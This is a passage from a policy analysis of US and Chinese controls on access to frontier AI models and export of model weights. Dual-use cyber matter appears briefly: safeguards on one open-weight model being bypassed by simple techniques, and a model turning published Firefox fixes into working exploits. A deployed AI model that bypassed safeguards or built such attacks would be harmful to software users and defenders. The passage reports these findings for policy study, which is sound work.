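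It is also unclear whether any partner was foreign, because OpenAI's announcement did not name the partners or give any nationality terms. OpenAI complained that this kind of process keeps the best tools from "global partners", among others, which suggests that at least some foreign customers had to wait. A foreign engineer at an American partner might still have had access, as foreign staff did under Lutnick's letter of the same day.

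The preview restricted three models, including the flagship, Sol. OpenAI said Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of exploit writing while producing about a third as much text. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some components of an attack, but did not build a complete working attack on its own. These results made caution about Sol reasonable. The reason for also limiting Terra to partners is less clear, because OpenAI said it performed about as well as GPT-5.5, which was already available to the public, at half the price. Terra may have been better at hacking than its overall performance suggested, but neither OpenAI nor the government gave this as the reason for restricting it.

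OpenAI accepted the arrangement as a short-term step and said it should not become "the long-term default". Twelve days after the preview began, on July 8, the administration cleared a broad launch, according to an Axios report quoted by the Center for American Progress.

### The unpublished framework

Within ten days of the administration clearing GPT-5.6, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the government would decide which companies and other organizations could use the newest models, citing two people familiar with the matter. Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had mostly chosen their own early customers, often including large businesses. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' AI releases. That denial does not rule out government selection of customers, because officials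 could leave the release date to the company and still decide who gets the model first.

The administration finished its framework by the August 1 deadline but did not publish it. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On August 4, officials met large technology companies at the White House. The next day, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that open models would be exempt.

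The exemption for open models protects small developers and researchers, but it fits poorly with the aim of controlling early access, because nobody can recall downloaded weights. It makes most sense while open models are much weaker than the best closed ones. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards against misuse.

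The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, although a coalition of groups from the left and right had asked for its release. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) points out that the large companies had seen the rules while most open-source developers had not. There is good reason to keep the hacking tests secret, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them, but that reason doesn't apply to the procedures for choosing partners or for complaining about a refusal.

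In early December, Newsquawk reported that a White House task force was also giving companies until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

### How voluntary the review is

No law requires a developer to show the government an unreleased model, and the executive order provides no penalty for declining. Developers still have reasons to take part. Government testers may know about attacks that a company's staff do not, and a company whose model has been tested is less likely to surprise officials after launch.

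Two weeks after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models, OpenAI agreed to a process it disliked. Kessler's testimony in July made the threat to other companies fairly explicit. HSF Kramer concludes that the threat of sudden export controls makes staying out of the process very risky, and the Center for American Progress argues that the government is in effect licensing releases.

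A developer that takes part in the government's review can still receive an order afterward. Anthropic let the government test Fable 5 before launch and still received the June 12 order. Developers therefore have reason to agree to whatever officials ask, during the review and after it. In this way the process can be harsher than a formal license, which usually sets out what the holder may do and for how long.

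The review is legally voluntary, but a company with a model close to Mythos's level would find it very hard to refuse. A determined company might defeat in court an order that treats use of a hosted model as an export, because the legal case for that is weak. But it would have to give up sales or risk criminal penalties during the case, whereas OpenAI lost only 12 days by cooperating.

An informal request is also difficult to challenge. A company can ask a court to review an order to stop, but if it agrees to a request, there may be no decision for the court to review. A business left off the list is in an even weaker position, because it may never learn whether the government or the developer excluded it. The administration has not revealed how it vets organizations for Mythos, according to DW.

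### Proposals for a power to block models

Anthropic had wanted Congress to give the government a defined power of this kind. In a June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei called for regulation that could block the unsafe public release of models like Mythos, according to HSF Kramer. After the export order ended, Anthropic wrote in its June 30 post that the rules should be set in law and apply equally to all frontier developers.

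On October 16, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to a few congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, called it "a translation of those ideas into legislative language" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*), but said it did not contain everything Anthropic wanted. The draft adds a specific test and procedure to the essay's general idea.

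According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Outside evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would have to report any such risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing an assessment.

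The department could not then block the model on its own. It would have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Either side could presumably appeal, as in other federal cases.

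Safety advocates objected strongly. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving a dangerous model available. The complaint has some merit, though a judge would already have to find a serious and imminent danger before blocking anything. Hashim objects, more seriously, that evaluators would need no license and that the department could never set standards for them. Developers could then look for a lenient evaluator, and the government might not hear about a danger in time to go to court. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Cimino said the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it.

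The FRONTIER Act, the main bill before Congress, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or limit a model's development, release or even use inside the company if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, according to Obernolte's office (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). According to a summary by PolicyRisk, provisional orders would lapse after about 45 days, while final orders could last up to 90 days and the Secretary could renew them.

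The developer could ask for a fast hearing within the government, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. It could then take the case to the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., and after that to the appeals court there, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). Congress would receive a copy of every order. A developer that disobeyed could face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, and willful violations could bring up to 10 years in prison.

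| | Who can block a model | What they must show | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export letter of June 2026 | Commerce Department, at once | Unacceptable risk that a military-intelligence user gets the model | Very limited |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Federal court, at the department's request | Imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 people killed or seriously hurt | Court decides before any block, then presumably ordinary appeal |
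| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary, at once | Imminent catastrophic risk | Fast hearing, then two levels of courts |

The public evidence about Fable 5 would probably not have met the test in Anthropic's draft. The department would have had to persuade a judge that the model posed a threat of disaster, even though Anthropic could show that eight other models had reproduced the one exploit in Amazon's report. A judge would at least have seen the government's evidence, including anything too secret to publish. But if the danger had been real, attackers could have kept using the model while the court considered the case.

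Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could still have acted on the Friday and justified the decision afterwards. The June order lasted 18 days, so one provisional order could have covered the whole period. Anthropic would have needed a fast hearing to get a useful ruling. But knowing from the start that he would have to defend his evidence might have made the Secretary more careful.

Trahan's office says the bill would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Even so, it might not prevent another order like the one in June. Lutnick justified his letter by the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, and a future Secretary could argue that export law still applies on that separate ground. To settle this, Congress would have to say whether the limit also covers export controls on hosted models.

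A bill by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would instead let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow dangerous models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune were preparing a bill that sources described as the only one with a chance of passing before 2027, according to Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026). Newsquawk later relayed a report that disagreements with Anthropic had put the Senate bill on hold. The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

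## China's draft controls of October 2026

On October 16, 2026, while Congress was debating who should be able to block an American model, China's commerce and science ministries proposed controls of their own. Their Announcement No. 48 would require a license to send the country's largest models abroad. Foreigners could still use those models over the internet without a license, whereas the US order of June 2026 had treated such use as an export.

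### The catalogue

The announcement would amend the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which the two ministries have revised several times since 2001. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the catalogue as one of China's three main export control documents, alongside two lists of dual-use items. Nobody may export a *prohibited* technology, but a company may export a *restricted* one with a license from the commerce authorities, who review the technology with science officials.

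Each entry has a code of six digits and a letter. In 266504X, the proposed entry for the largest models, 26 is the year, 65 the industry and 04 the sequence number. The final letter is X for a restricted technology and J for a prohibited one.

The catalogue became important for AI in August 2020, when the ministries restricted speech-recognition interfaces and technology that analyzes users' data to make personalized content recommendations. The US government was then pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok, a video app that depends on a recommendation algorithm. After the revision, ByteDance needed the Chinese government's permission to transfer that algorithm to an American buyer.

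### What the draft would add

The October draft has 40 new entries: 23 on AI, 12 on solar power and 5 on biomedicine. It would prohibit exports of 14 of these technologies and restrict exports of the other 26, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

| | Prohibited | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service | Models trained on "important data" and then offered as a service; the largest or most capable models |
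| Agents (AI systems that plan and carry out tasks) | Advanced agents mainly for defense, critical infrastructure or core government work | Other advanced agents |
| Cyber tools | AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | AI-assisted discovery of software flaws |
| Hardware | No entries on chips or clusters | Design of advanced AI and memory chips; technology for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips |

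Chinese data law treats core data as the most sensitive class of information and important data as the next. If a developer trained a model on either, the model's size makes no difference, according to *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), an explanation by 玉渊谭天, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster.

Other models need a license if they meet any one of three tests:

- The developer used at least 10^26 operations to train the model, the same threshold as in the US rule of January 2025.
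- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- Its capability "达到全球领先水平", or "reaches a globally leading level".

Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) reports that a note to the draft defines the globally leading level as the world's top 10 on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export. A model below the two size thresholds might therefore need a license when it comes out but not a few months later, once newer models have overtaken it. Developers will want to know which evaluations count, since a model can rank fifth at writing code and twentieth at answering medical questions.

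The parameter test would cover some models that the US rule would have missed, because a model that uses only some of its parameters on each token can have more than 2 trillion parameters and still be trained with well under 10^26 operations.

The ministries did not name any models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters, according to Chan (2026) in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*. The Chinese magazine writer 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, adds Baidu's closed model ERNIE 5.0 to this group. 荣 also writes that DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters but would meet the ranking test. The draft controls do not cover it because DeepSeek has already published its weights.

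The draft would also restrict agent technology that can break a task into at least 20 steps, run at least 60 agents together or choose among at least 200 outside tools, provided it is accurate enough. 荣 thinks this could include the agent frameworks of Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. A separate set of tests covers fast decision-making in changing conditions and requires, among other things, that the system beat 90 percent of humans at standard games. These tests seem to be aimed at military uses, but they might also cover the technology behind some AI players of commercial video games.

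The draft would restrict chip designs for manufacturing processes of 14 nanometers or below, a fairly undemanding threshold by 2026 standards, but not the finished chips. A Chinese company could still sell such a chip abroad but would need a license to sell its design there.

The entry on finding software flaws could affect defenders as well as attackers, as the Wassenaar controls did. The commerce ministry did not mention an exemption for reporting or fixing flaws in its published answers. A foreign software company could presumably still use a hosted Chinese model to check its code, but it might have to wait for a license to run the model on its own computers.

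### Transferring a model or providing a service

The commerce ministry explained the limits of the draft in a Q&A, reproduced in 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). Whether something counts as an export depends mainly on whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad is therefore an export, but letting foreign customers use it through an API, an app, a website or other online software is not.

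This is close to what BIS told cloud companies before 2026, and it avoids the need to explain how an answer to a prompt could count as a transfer of the model. But it does nothing to prevent distillation, since nobody would need a license to give a foreign laboratory access to a Chinese model's answers.

The ministry also excluded "lightweight" deployment on a customer's own device. This exclusion fits the principle less well, because a model that runs on a phone in Brazil has to be copied to Brazil. The ministry may have thought that models small enough for a phone posed little risk, but it didn't give a reason.

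Both exclusions apply to restricted models. The ministry did not say whether a company could offer foreigners online access to a prohibited model, such as one trained on core data, so a cautious company would ask before doing so.

The draft controls exclude technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. Companies could get automatic licenses for some other exports, including new open-source releases, data centers that Chinese companies build and run abroad, and joint research that uses foreign resources. The ministry says these licenses would let companies export more or less as soon as they file. A restricted model on a company's own cloud abroad could also qualify, because the ministry considers the risk relatively controllable.

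### Registration, and foreigners inside China

Most of the announcement was a proposal, open for comment until November 15. As of October 28, Token Runner had found no amended draft or final catalogue on the ministry's pages. One part took effect immediately, on October 16, and requires companies to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any technology on the draft list. The requirement also covers exports they had begun but not finished.

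The announcement's Chinese text, in 新华网's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026), gives four situations that require registration:

1. A company transfers ownership of the technology abroad.
2. A company licenses technology from inside China for use abroad.
3. The owner of technology in China, or whoever controls that owner, changes to a foreign party.
4. The ministry requires registration in some other case, by notice or similar means.

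The company must name the recipient and the destination, describe the technology and its purpose, and estimate the value of the deal. It must also work out for itself whether its technology is on the list. Registration gives officials early warning of deals they might want to stop, but it is not a license, and the announcement does not say that the ministry must approve the form before the export goes ahead.

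None of the four situations covers a foreign employee who sees controlled technology inside China. A Canadian engineer at an AI company in Beijing could apparently work on its model without a license, because nothing leaves the country. She would probably need one to take the weights home to Toronto. The same would apply to a Chinese citizen who received them in Toronto, because the controls depend on where the technology goes.

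Announcement No. 48 has no equivalent of the American deemed-export rule or of the June order's ban on Anthropic's own foreign employees. Foreign staff could still be restricted, because the fourth situation lets the ministry add cases, and China's separate Export Control Law, which governs its dual-use lists, covers giving controlled items to foreign individuals.

### Four ways to take a model abroad

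Suppose a developer in Hangzhou has an unpublished model with 3 trillion parameters, trained without core or important data. The parameter count alone makes it restricted. The developer wants to send the weights to its subsidiary in Singapore, run the model on servers there, serve customers in Brazil from its data center in China, and eventually publish the weights.

| Step | Under the draft catalogue | Under the registration rule |
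|---|---|---|
| Sends the weights to Singapore | License needed, perhaps automatic | Must register |
| Runs the model on servers in Singapore | License needed, perhaps automatic | Must register |
| Serves Brazil from China | No license | Apparently no need to register |
| Publishes the weights | Automatic license | Must register |

The first two steps are one export, and the type of license depends mainly on who controls the servers. If the servers belong to the developer's cloud, an automatic license may be available. If the subsidiary rents them from an American cloud company, the developer might have to apply for an ordinary license, because it would have less control over the copy. The developer would almost certainly need an ordinary license if the subsidiary gave the weights to a bank in Singapore to run on the bank's computers.

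Transferring the weights to the subsidiary as part of an investment would not avoid the rules. Since July 1, 2026, regulations on outbound investment have extended technology-export controls to such transfers, according to the law firm Zhong Lun's *China’s Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026*.

Having customers in Brazil does not change the result. If the developer served them from Singapore instead, the controls would still not cover the service, but the developer would first have to transfer the weights there lawfully.

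The order of the steps matters more, because once the developer has published the weights under an automatic license, it can presumably send them to Singapore or anywhere else without another license. As under the US rule of January 2025, publishing a model's weights would be easier than sending them to one company. A developer that wants to keep its model closed would face the most paperwork.

### Beijing's reasons

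The ministry's first stated reason was security. It said attackers could use AI-driven malware against critical infrastructure and government systems, and that this technology could endanger national security if non-state actors or malicious entities obtained it. It also said the controls would help keep AI under human control. It described the revision as routine and "not aimed at any particular country, region or entity" (Token Runner's translation).

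Security is a plausible reason for the entries on cyber tools. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Anthropic's Mythos had worried Beijing by showing how much AI could add to cyberattacks. Security is a less convincing reason for the draft as a whole, because making a company register when a foreigner buys it does little to stop malware but helps keep valuable technology in Chinese hands.

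That provision closely matches the case of Manus, an AI agent developed in China. The company behind Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and in December the American company Meta announced that it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities opened an investigation within two weeks and prohibited the purchase in April 2026. Manus said in August that the deal had been cancelled. 荣 considers the case an important influence on the new controls.

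OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* reports that, before the draft came out, regulators asked leading companies how to prevent Western buyers from acquiring China's advanced technology and best start-ups. After its release, Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, said the draft would help prevent foreigners from "cherry-picking" certain cutting-edge technologies, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

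Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Associated Press that the draft could be a reaction to Western countries' own sovereignty requirements for AI and other technologies. The June order against Anthropic may have strengthened the case for controls, but it probably did not start the process. According to 玉渊谭天, work on the draft began in the first half of 2026, and the Manus investigation began months before the order.

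The same account contrasts China's technical thresholds with American rules that sort countries into friends and rivals. The contrast is partly fair because the draft has no list of barred countries. But the ministry promised easier exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, so a country's alignment could still matter. Officials deciding on ordinary licenses will also know the destination, and nothing in the ministry's explanation prevents them from treating Singapore and the United States differently.

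### The effect on open-weight models

Some of the options discussed in July went much further than the October draft. Officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreigners' ability to download model weights, according to OODA Loop. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* reports that the options included keeping the most capable future models entirely within China. The October draft leaves existing open-weight models alone and promises a quick license for new ones. According to 玉渊谭天, two lawyers who took part in the discussions said the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns.

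The first results under the registration rule were also mild. On October 22, less than a week after the announcement, the state-affiliated account said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). MiniMax made a similar statement about some of its models to the Hong Kong stock exchange the next day. These two prominent companies may have been processed unusually fast because of the international attention, so it's hard to know how a small start-up would fare.

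The draft itself therefore gives Chinese developers little reason to stop publishing weights. Foreign companies that have already downloaded a Chinese model can keep it, and the draft would not stop others from downloading it. Access to future versions is at risk, however. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the outflow of models, though it is not doing so now.

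Until October, a Chinese developer could publish a new model without going through this licensing system. If the draft becomes law, a developer of a restricted model will need a license each time, and officials could slow or end automatic licensing if they became more worried about what the models could do. Two months before the draft, Webster (2026) argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing wanted both openness and control and had not decided how to balance them. In a July speech, Xi Jinping had called for open source and for keeping AI secure and controllable. Automatic licensing lets the government put off that choice, but only for models that developers haven't yet published.

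## Security gained and access lost

Chinese developers still publish the weights of some of their best models, and China's draft controls would let them continue. A foreign intelligence service will therefore be able, sooner or later, to download a model about as good as the one the US government is withholding. A ban on foreign users can delay this, and the delay is most useful if defenders spend it fixing their software. In the meantime, other foreign users lose access too.

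### The case for keeping rivals out

The fear behind Lutnick's June letter, that foreign military intelligence would get Anthropic's models, is reasonable in itself. An intelligence service that finds an unknown flaw in common software can break into foreign ministries, phone networks and power companies. A model that finds flaws cheaply would let it do this more often, even if it never had the model's weights. An article in Just Security makes the same point about AI answers in general. A user in a restricted country might get an American model to write code for a missile guidance system or draw up plans for a radar component, even if the developer guards the weights perfectly.

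Restriction may also give defenders time to repair their software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) defends Anthropic's decision in April to offer Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations. Those organizations found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had a similar tool. By this account, the head start lasted about five months, until the Chinese developer Zhipu (Z.ai) released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that can also build complete attacks on its own. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards.

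Anthropic was judging its own program here, and a flaw still has to be fixed after it is found. But Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reasons similarly in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, treating the gap between closed and open-weight models as time to prepare for defenders who can use the best closed ones.

An experiment with the Firefox browser shows how attackers can exploit even a short delay in delivering security fixes. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes the code of a fix some time before the update reaches users, and an attacker can study it to work out the flaw. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman, Barry and colleagues (2026) had GLM-5.3 do this, and it produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. A victim only had to load a web page for the attacker to read files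 on the computer and steal saved passwords.

The result also complicates the argument for giving defenders a head start. When defenders use a restricted model to find thousands of flaws, developers publish fixes, and attackers with a weaker model can use each fix to see where to look. The head start is therefore most useful to organizations that install updates quickly.

The last argument for restriction is that it would slow imitation. Anthropic has said that Chinese laboratories owe part of their recent progress to distilling American models. Some US officials suggested retaliating with export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, according to Tech Policy Press. If Anthropic is right, cutting off access would delay the models that end a head start. This could be the largest gain from restriction, but it is also the hardest to measure.

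### How far open-weight models trail

The length of a head start depends on how soon an open-weight model matches a closed one. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this on a general index of ability. For each open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. The leading open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days before Raschka compared them on December 3, which puts open-weight models about three months behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5 had reached Ergo's score on its release in June.

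Other general measures give similar results. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by the research group Epoch AI, gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average since January at four months.

Open-weight models lag further behind closed models in hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, October 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored highest among open-weight models on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, and that closed models had reached the same score six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI had estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

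AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer of these tests, and because poor planning, as well as poor hacking, can stall a model.

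AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports a later test of one of the two models restricted by the June order. It compared Mythos 5 with Kimi K3.1 Pro on three new simulated networks with stronger defenses. The models performed about equally well, and neither completed AISI's hardest network. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach this level. Moonshot published its weights on November 4, 148 days after Anthropic released Mythos 5 on June 9. Anyone with enough computing power could then download a rough equal of Mythos 5, at least for this kind of attack.

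### How much delay the order could have caused

Suppose a government cuts a rival off from a model completely. If the block ends before an equally good open-weight model appears, the rival gets the original back. If the block lasts longer, the rival downloads the substitute. Either way,

delay ≤ the shorter of (length of the block, wait for an equal open-weight model)

With a lag of six and a half months, the middle of Epoch AI's range for cybersecurity, even a permanent block with no leaks would delay a rival by at most

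6.5 × 30.4 ≈ 198 days

The June order could have delayed a rival by the 18 days it lasted, about a tenth of that maximum. The share depends on the assumed lag.

| Wait for an equal open-weight model | Days | 18 days as a share |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, on December 3, 2026 | 93 | 19% |
| Cybersecurity, low end of AISI's range (4 months) | 122 | 15% |
| Actual wait for an equal of Mythos 5 in AISI's tests | 148 | 12% |
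| Cybersecurity, middle of Epoch AI's range (6.5 months) | 198 | 9% |

The row for general ability makes the typical wait look too short, because open-weight models advance in jumps and the row measures the lag on the day of a big release. When Kimi's weights came out, the model was only 64 days behind the closed model it matched, Fable 5.1. By then, someone waiting for a match to Mythos 5's hacking ability had waited 148 days.

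The real gain from the order was probably well under 18 days. Anthropic already refused customers in China and Russia, and it had given Mythos 5 only to selected organizations. Among spies, the order therefore hindered only those with a false account or a contact inside one of those organizations. Spies using Fable would also have had to get past its safeguards. Other American models stayed online throughout. Chinese intelligence may not have to wait for published weights, since it could ask a Chinese developer for an unreleased model.

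Defenders also gained little from the 18 days. Nobody outside the company had access to Mythos 5 for the first two weeks, so defenders could not use it to get ahead of attackers. Anthropic's other models remained available, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, so members of Project Glasswing could presumably keep using the older Mythos Preview. In April, by contrast, Anthropic had given defenders access while keeping attackers out, and defenders found the 10,000 flaws in the months that followed.

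Some critics think restriction had become pointless even before the order ended. Shortly before June 26, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urged organizations to prepare for AI-assisted attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this to mean that the agencies no longer thought governments could keep such abilities from malicious users. That is a fair reading of the warning, but calling the debate moot goes too far. No open-weight model matched Mythos 5 in the next four months, which left useful time for patching.

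Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the government's reversal showed how hard the order was to sustain while similar abilities were available elsewhere. The reversal is weak evidence for this, because officials lifted the order after Anthropic had improved a safeguard and made several commitments. They might have kept it longer without those concessions.

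### What would make the gain larger

The estimate depends mainly on the assumption that good open-weight models will keep appearing. Webster notes that the releases have continued, although observers have predicted since January 2025 that Beijing would force Chinese developers to close their models. If the releases stopped, a criminal gang or a small country's spy agency might have to wait years for a model as good as the best American one. China's own intelligence services would lose much less, because they could presumably still use the closed Chinese models. An end to open releases would therefore make restriction more effective against almost everyone except China, the rival that worries Washington most.

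Open-weight models may also be weaker than their scores suggest. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds that they lag by four to six months on tests with public questions but by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private results may be more reliable. A ten-month lag would raise the maximum delay to about 304 days.

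The lag has also been much longer in the past. According to SemiAnalysis, open models took until July 2024 to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI released in early 2023. A similar gap could open if American companies kept a new training method secret.

Finally, the wait may itself depend on access. If Chinese developers need answers from American models to keep up, a lasting block would lengthen the wait. If it grew from six and a half months to nine, for example, the ceiling would also be nine months, and rivals would face the longer wait for each new model as long as the block held. An 18-day order could hardly have had this effect. A lasting ban might, if it stopped the false accounts that Anthropic's own bans had missed. But a provider can also act against distillation by looking for unusual volume, without barring all foreign users.

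### Chokepoints

Sherman (2026) points out in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that governments have found it much harder to control exports of software and data than of physical goods. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, expects the same of AI because it thinks export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. Officials can trace a machine by its serial number, assess the security of the building where it is stored, and visit to check that the buyer still has it and uses it as promised. A model offered over the internet has no stock to count and no site to visit. A customer signs up with an email address and can hide their location with a cheap commercial service. An American customer can also pass the model's answers on to anyone.

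A hosted model does, however, have a chokepoint in the provider's servers. AISI points out that the developer of a closed model can detect misuse, improve its safeguards, control who has access and withdraw the model, as Anthropic did worldwide in June.

R Street is right on the narrower point that the chokepoint works badly for an order about citizenship, because a provider usually doesn't know who is foreign. It works well for orders to withdraw a model, close certain accounts or serve only a list of customers. R Street also says that the deemed-export rule made compliance impossible because a company can't use location to block a foreign-born engineer in its own office. That seems wrong for staff, since an employer has hiring papers and can close an employee's account, but Anthropic couldn't solve the problem for its customers.

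A developer cannot cut off access to an open-weight model after publishing its weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints. Of the controls in force or proposed by late 2026, only those applied before publication or to hardware could still affect an open-weight model. A government can require a license before its own developers release the weights, though the US chose not to in its January 2025 rule. It can also restrict the chips that developers use to train the next model, or the large data centers that rent them out, as BIS did in November 2026. The US government cannot control what Chinese developers publish, so it must rely mainly on hardware controls for Chinese models.

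Hardware controls work slowly and do not affect a model that is already online. According to a second article in Just Security, controls on chip-making equipment still impose real costs and delays and may buy time, but they probably cannot decide who leads in AI when developers worldwide build on each other's open models.

Blocking publication would also be a much more drastic step than closing an account. *Responsibility follows control* would allow it only if product safeguards and rules on use could not prevent a serious danger in time. The essay also calls for extraordinary evidence first, but accepts that the best argument for acting early is that nobody can take published weights back. A mistaken order against a hosted model is at least easy to reverse, as Lutnick's third letter was.

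### Foreign staff, customers and testers

Export officials can control too little or too much. If they control too little, adversaries get military capabilities, while the consequences of controlling too much are "equally dire but more complicated to explain", according to CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*. In June, harm from excessive controls affected several groups with no connection to foreign intelligence.

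The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. How many people that meant is unclear. Counts of foreign-born researchers would give too high a number, because many of them have become citizens or hold green cards and so are not foreign persons. But even a modest share can disrupt most of a laboratory's work. Suppose a fifth of the staff are foreign persons, spread at random over teams of eight. The chance that a team has none is

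0.8^8 ≈ 0.17

so about five teams in six would have at least one member who could not touch the model the team was building.

Customers faced the same problem. Legion, the California company that sued, had developers in Canada who lost access to the tool they worked with. HSF Kramer warns multinational companies that their American offices may have access to a model they are not allowed to share with foreign colleagues, whether abroad or in the same office. It advises clients to check their supplier contracts and plan for a sudden loss of access. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls to check AI users' nationality. With such controls, a New York bank would have to check its analysts' immigration status before letting them use the model to summarize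 a document.

Allied defenders lost access too. The Next Web reports that AISI was evaluating the models when the order cut it off. The administration was worried about weaknesses in Fable's safeguards, but its order stopped an allied government's experts from looking for them. The European Union had been trying to get access to Mythos to study what it meant for European security.

A nationality rule would also reduce Americans' privacy, since they would have to show a passport or similar proof to keep access to a service they were always allowed to use. A company that stored citizenship records with people's conversations would have a file on who asks what, sorted by nationality, which would be a prime target for foreign intelligence services.

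The loss of trust is harder to measure. R Street argues that the order showed other countries that the United States could cut them off at any time without having to say why, and so gave them a reason to build their own AI. HSF Kramer asks whether businesses outside the United States should rely on American models at all. A commentary in Lawfare calls it a fallacy that the United States can capture most of the economic gains from AI by reserving its best models for itself. At a minimum, denying foreigners a model reduces the number of paying customers who could help fund the next one.

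### Allied governments and the G7 summit

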